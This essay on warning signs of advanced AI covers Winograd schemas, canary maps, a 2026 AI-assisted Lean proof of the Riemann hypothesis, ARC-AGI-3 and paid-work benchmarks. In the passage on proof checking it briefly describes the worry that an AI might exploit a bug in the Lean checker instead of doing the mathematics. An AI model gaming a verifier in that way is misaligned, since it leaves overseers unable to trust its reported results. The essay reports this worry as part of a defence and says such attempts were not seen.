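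A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The program has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), co-written by Gary Marcus, found that programs had exceeded 90% accuracy by 2019, so they had reached this milestone before Etzioni named it as a canary. One objection, raised in a discussion of *Response to Oren Etzioni’s “How to know if artificial intelligence…”*, was that developers could tune a program to such a rigid format without giving it much understanding.

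Etzioni thought the full Turing test, in which a machine passes for a person in open conversation, would come too late to serve as a warning. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time, but few people concluded that human-level AI had arrived. The other canaries caused little alarm either. Driverless rides opened to the public less than eight months after the article, but nobody had agreed in advance how to respond.

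Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic way to choose warning signs. Experts list the advances that AI still needs, then draw an arrow from each advance to any others it would help bring about. An advance with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, because reaching it could lead to several others in quick succession. Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with two maps, one of progress toward high-level machine intelligence and one of ways that AI might undermine democracy.

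The book-chapter version of *Artificial Canaries* describes the method as a prototype. One difficulty is that experts can map only the advances they think AI needs, and they can be wrong. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without the humanlike understanding that researchers had expected it to need. Another difficulty is that the advances can be vague. One candidate on the map was flexible memory, the ability to store information and revise it later, and people could disagree about whether an AI that keeps notes for itself has it.

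### Six months of mathematics

Mathematics avoids the problem of vagueness, since a theorem has an exact statement. The most famous open problem was the Riemann hypothesis, from 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) control how far the number of primes strays from a simple formula. These inputs are complex numbers, which have two coordinates, and the hypothesis is that the first coordinate is ½ for every zero apart from some well-understood ones. If it never exceeds θ, the formula's error for the primes up to x is roughly

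x^θ

ignoring a factor that grows slowly. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴. With θ = ½, the formula is wrong by at most about 10¹², a tiny fraction of the total. With θ = 7/8, it could be wrong by 10²¹, or about 5%.

At the start of 2026, AI was still far from solving problems like this. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a trial of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. One of the mathematicians involved said an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) calls the six months that followed the craziest in the history of mathematics.

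| 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| May | AI disproves a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, open for 80 years |
| August | Claude raises the share of zeta zeros known to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2% |
| September | AI solves the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems |
| October | OpenAI releases hundreds of results at once |
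| October | AI proves the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, with θ = 7/8 |
| November | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis |

Experts could easily have taken false comfort from the August result. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it came after an employee had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself and Claude had failed. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may have been right about the mathematics, because Alpöge's own timeline of the proof begins only on 6 October, with an OpenAI result. It ends 41 days later, on 16 November. One advance had made a much larger one possible. Cremer and Whittlestone's map would show that link as an arrow, but nobody had drawn it beforehand.

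Forecasters expected a much longer wait. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus forecast was about 2035 just before the announcement and in the 2040s as recently as July. Even if we take the July forecast as 2040, its forecast ratio is about 0.03, slightly worse than Wilbur Wright's. Mowshowitz adds that many Metaculus users rarely update their numbers, so users' real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone at dinner the evening before the announcement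 asked him whether a proof was "still several more years" away, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

### What people contributed and what they could check

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had by chance posted four questions to ask about any such proof: whether the formal statement matches the problem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four satisfactorily within a day. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

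One of those programs came with a proof that it could not accept a false proof. Its developer had built it that year because AI models had become good at finding bugs in Lean. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that people worried an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though he had never seen one try this unless someone had asked it to. The proof those programs checked is therefore about as well checked as any milestone in this history, including the Soviet tokamak's temperature.

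How much the AI contributed is harder to check, because the main witness is Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude. By his account, he first saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the matching real one. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He was especially struck by Claude's suggestion that the argument needed a chain of √X steps of one construction for a weighted count of the primes up to X.

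Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, infers that current AI could not have found the proof alone. Alpöge's account shows that an expert steered the work, but not that the work needed one. By comparison, most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. By late 2026, then, AI could do a lot of research mathematics with almost no guidance, though an expert had guided its most famous result.

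Few mathematicians doubted the theorem, but many were unhappy with the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge joked that a written version ran to 250,000 pages before giving the real figure of 60,000. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a real proof must give people insight. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the argument to take some time to digest. People have already digested the quasi-Riemann result, whose implications one mathematician called "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*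 (2026).

This dispute is mostly about what mathematics is for and matters less for judging how capable AI has become, but it shows how a milestone can lose its meaning. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a common feeling among mathematicians that proofs had always been a proxy for understanding. That proxy works only while nobody can produce a proof without understanding. Chess had already failed as a proxy for general intelligence in the same way.

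### Whether the proof says anything about other work

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2017 that there would be no fire alarm for AGI, responded to the proof by calling the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He said people had named it in advance more often than any other mathematical result. He also compared the announcement to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not weapons-grade but has already undergone most of the enrichment work needed to become so.

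The written record only partly supports his claim about naming. None of Etzioni's four canaries was mathematical. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did feature the hypothesis, but to illustrate a different danger, an AI that turns the solar system into a computer to prove it. Still, Yudkowsky is right that the choice of problem matters. When AI solved lesser-known problems, skeptics could say that those problems happened to be easy for it, but they can't say this about the one mathematicians had most wanted to solve for decades.

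Marcus thinks the proof shows little about AI in general. Claude relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people spent years writing. Medicine and business have nothing similar, and nobody can check a diagnosis or a business plan the way Lean checks a proof. Marcus compares the result to Deep Blue's victory, an amazing feat that did not generalize to much else. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had made the same comparison in September about the Navier–Stokes result, and that such comparisons raised the question of whether AI would "solve" mathematics as people say it has solved chess.

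The comparison with Deep Blue is unfair in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers questions about medicine. But Marcus has a good point about checking, and Yudkowsky partly agrees with him, since he expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". They disagree about how much that covers. Marcus thinks it leaves out most paid work, while Yudkowsky thinks it includes improving AI, which would eventually let AI do everything else. Whether AI can do the work that METR found it could not yet do alone, such as the most important parts of training, will test this disagreement better than another theorem.

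### A reasoning test that lasted eight months

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, designs puzzles that people find easy and AI finds hard. They are meant to test how well a system copes with something new, an ability that knowledge of mathematics or law can't supply. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions. Players discover the rules and the goal by trying things, and an AI system's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all the games and the leading AI models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

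In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. The foundation verified the result, and Mowshowitz quotes it in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). But the software that connected the model to the games in that run was adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard software, the same model scored 70.3%, less than the 79% that Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

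Almost 30 points of the record score therefore came from the software around the model. If that software helped the model remember what it had tried, the same help would be useful in many jobs. But if it contained hints about how such games usually work, the score would partly reflect the knowledge of the people who wrote the software, as Deep Blue's hand-tuned rules did. The standard setup is a safer signal because everyone knows beforehand what it includes. Even with that setup, scores rose from under 1% to 79% in eight months, which is remarkable.

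François Chollet, who created the tests, wrote in 2024 that passing one would not amount to AGI. He thought AGI would arrive when people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI. If so, the signal to watch is how long each new test lasts. The first version, from 2019, lasted about five years, and the third lasted eight months. Some of that difference is due to effort, since companies now work on famous tests as soon as they appear. Every model could still fail a new test, which would be good evidence that AI lacks something.

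Nobody pays to have unfamiliar games played, so a perfect score at them is weak evidence about when AI will be widely useful. It is stronger evidence about whether AI will need long practice in each new job, as Narayanan expects, though the rules of a small game are much simpler than those of a hospital or a law firm.

### Tests on paid work

A more direct approach is to give AI work that people have been paid to do. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work and completed them. Other professionals then compared each result with an AI's without knowing which was which. In September 2025 the graders judged the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 less than three months later.

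*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, worth more than $140,000 in total. The projects range from architecture to animation and game design. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In October 2025, they accepted six of the best system's projects, or 2.5%.

Two tests of paid work thus gave nearly opposite impressions of AI within weeks of each other. Much of the gap probably comes from the size of the tasks. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of them have to be right, and an AI gets each one right 70% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole project succeeds only

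0.7¹⁰ = 2.8% of the time.

At 90% per part, the figure would be 35%, and at 99% it would be 90%. A score on whole projects can therefore stay near zero for years and then rise quickly. The 2025 scores on both tests are old by AI's standards, and a score of 2.5% was never good evidence that AI was far from doing such work.

These tests are harder to pass with a narrow trick than a test built on one kind of puzzle, because their projects vary so much. The results are also harder to check than a proof, because people have to grade the work and may disagree. *Remote Labor Index* keeps most of its projects private so that companies can't train on them, but this requires outsiders to trust its designers. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks in its own test, but it has an interest in how its models score.

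Of the three signals, paid work is the closest to an outcome that matters. The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI by how well and how cheaply AI does professional tasks. If an AI could complete 90% of freelance projects, the remaining obstacles would mostly be to adoption, such as customers' trust and legal responsibility. This milestone would therefore give little warning. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come earlier, but it would be harder to interpret. Any choice of signal involves some of this trade-off, because a milestone is more convincing when less work remains, but that also leaves less time to act.

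### How far one result should move a forecast

Suppose that before November 2026 someone thought there was a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that AI would be able to do nearly all remote paid work within five years. Suppose they also thought that, if this was true, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a 60% chance of appearing by the end of that month. The proof's likelihood ratio then depends on how easily they thought a system could excel at mathematics without being good at much else.

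| Chance of the proof if the capability is far | Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 | 1.5 to 4 | 27% |
| 20% | 60 ÷ 20 = 3 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 6% | 60 ÷ 6 = 10 | 10 to 4 | 71% |

Someone persuaded by Marcus would choose a number like the one in the first row, and someone persuaded by Yudkowsky would choose a number nearer to the one in the last row.

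If passing a milestone raises a forecast, missing it should lower the forecast. In the middle row, the chance of seeing no proof was 40% if the capability is near and 80% if it is far, a ratio of 0.5. If November had passed without a proof, the 20% forecast should have fallen to 11%.

Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice when milestones share a cause. Three independent milestones with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 27, raising a probability of 20% to 87%. But if the same improvement in AI models produced the proof, the ARC-AGI-3 score and better results on paid work, anyone who had seen the first should have expected the others. If the second and third then have ratios of only 1.2, the odds are multiplied by 3 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 4.3, and the probability rises to 52%.

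Traders also make updates of this kind. Mowshowitz reports that within a week of the proof, traders raised the chance that someone would settle another Millennium problem, P versus NP, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly find every answer that it can quickly check. The traders had treated the week's news as evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 19. Mowshowitz thinks that they overreacted, but also that 5% had been too low, in which case part of the jump corrected an earlier mistake.

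History can't determine the right ratio. Suppose historians found twenty closely comparable cases in earlier technologies. In ten, the larger capability was near, and six of those had a milestone like the Riemann proof. In the other ten, it was far off, and two had such a milestone. The estimated ratio would be 3, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 11, which includes every ratio in the table. The real record has far fewer close comparisons, and people disagree about which ones they are. Marcus chose Deep Blue, after which general AI was still decades away, and Yudkowsky chose enriched uranium, which is most of the way to a bomb.
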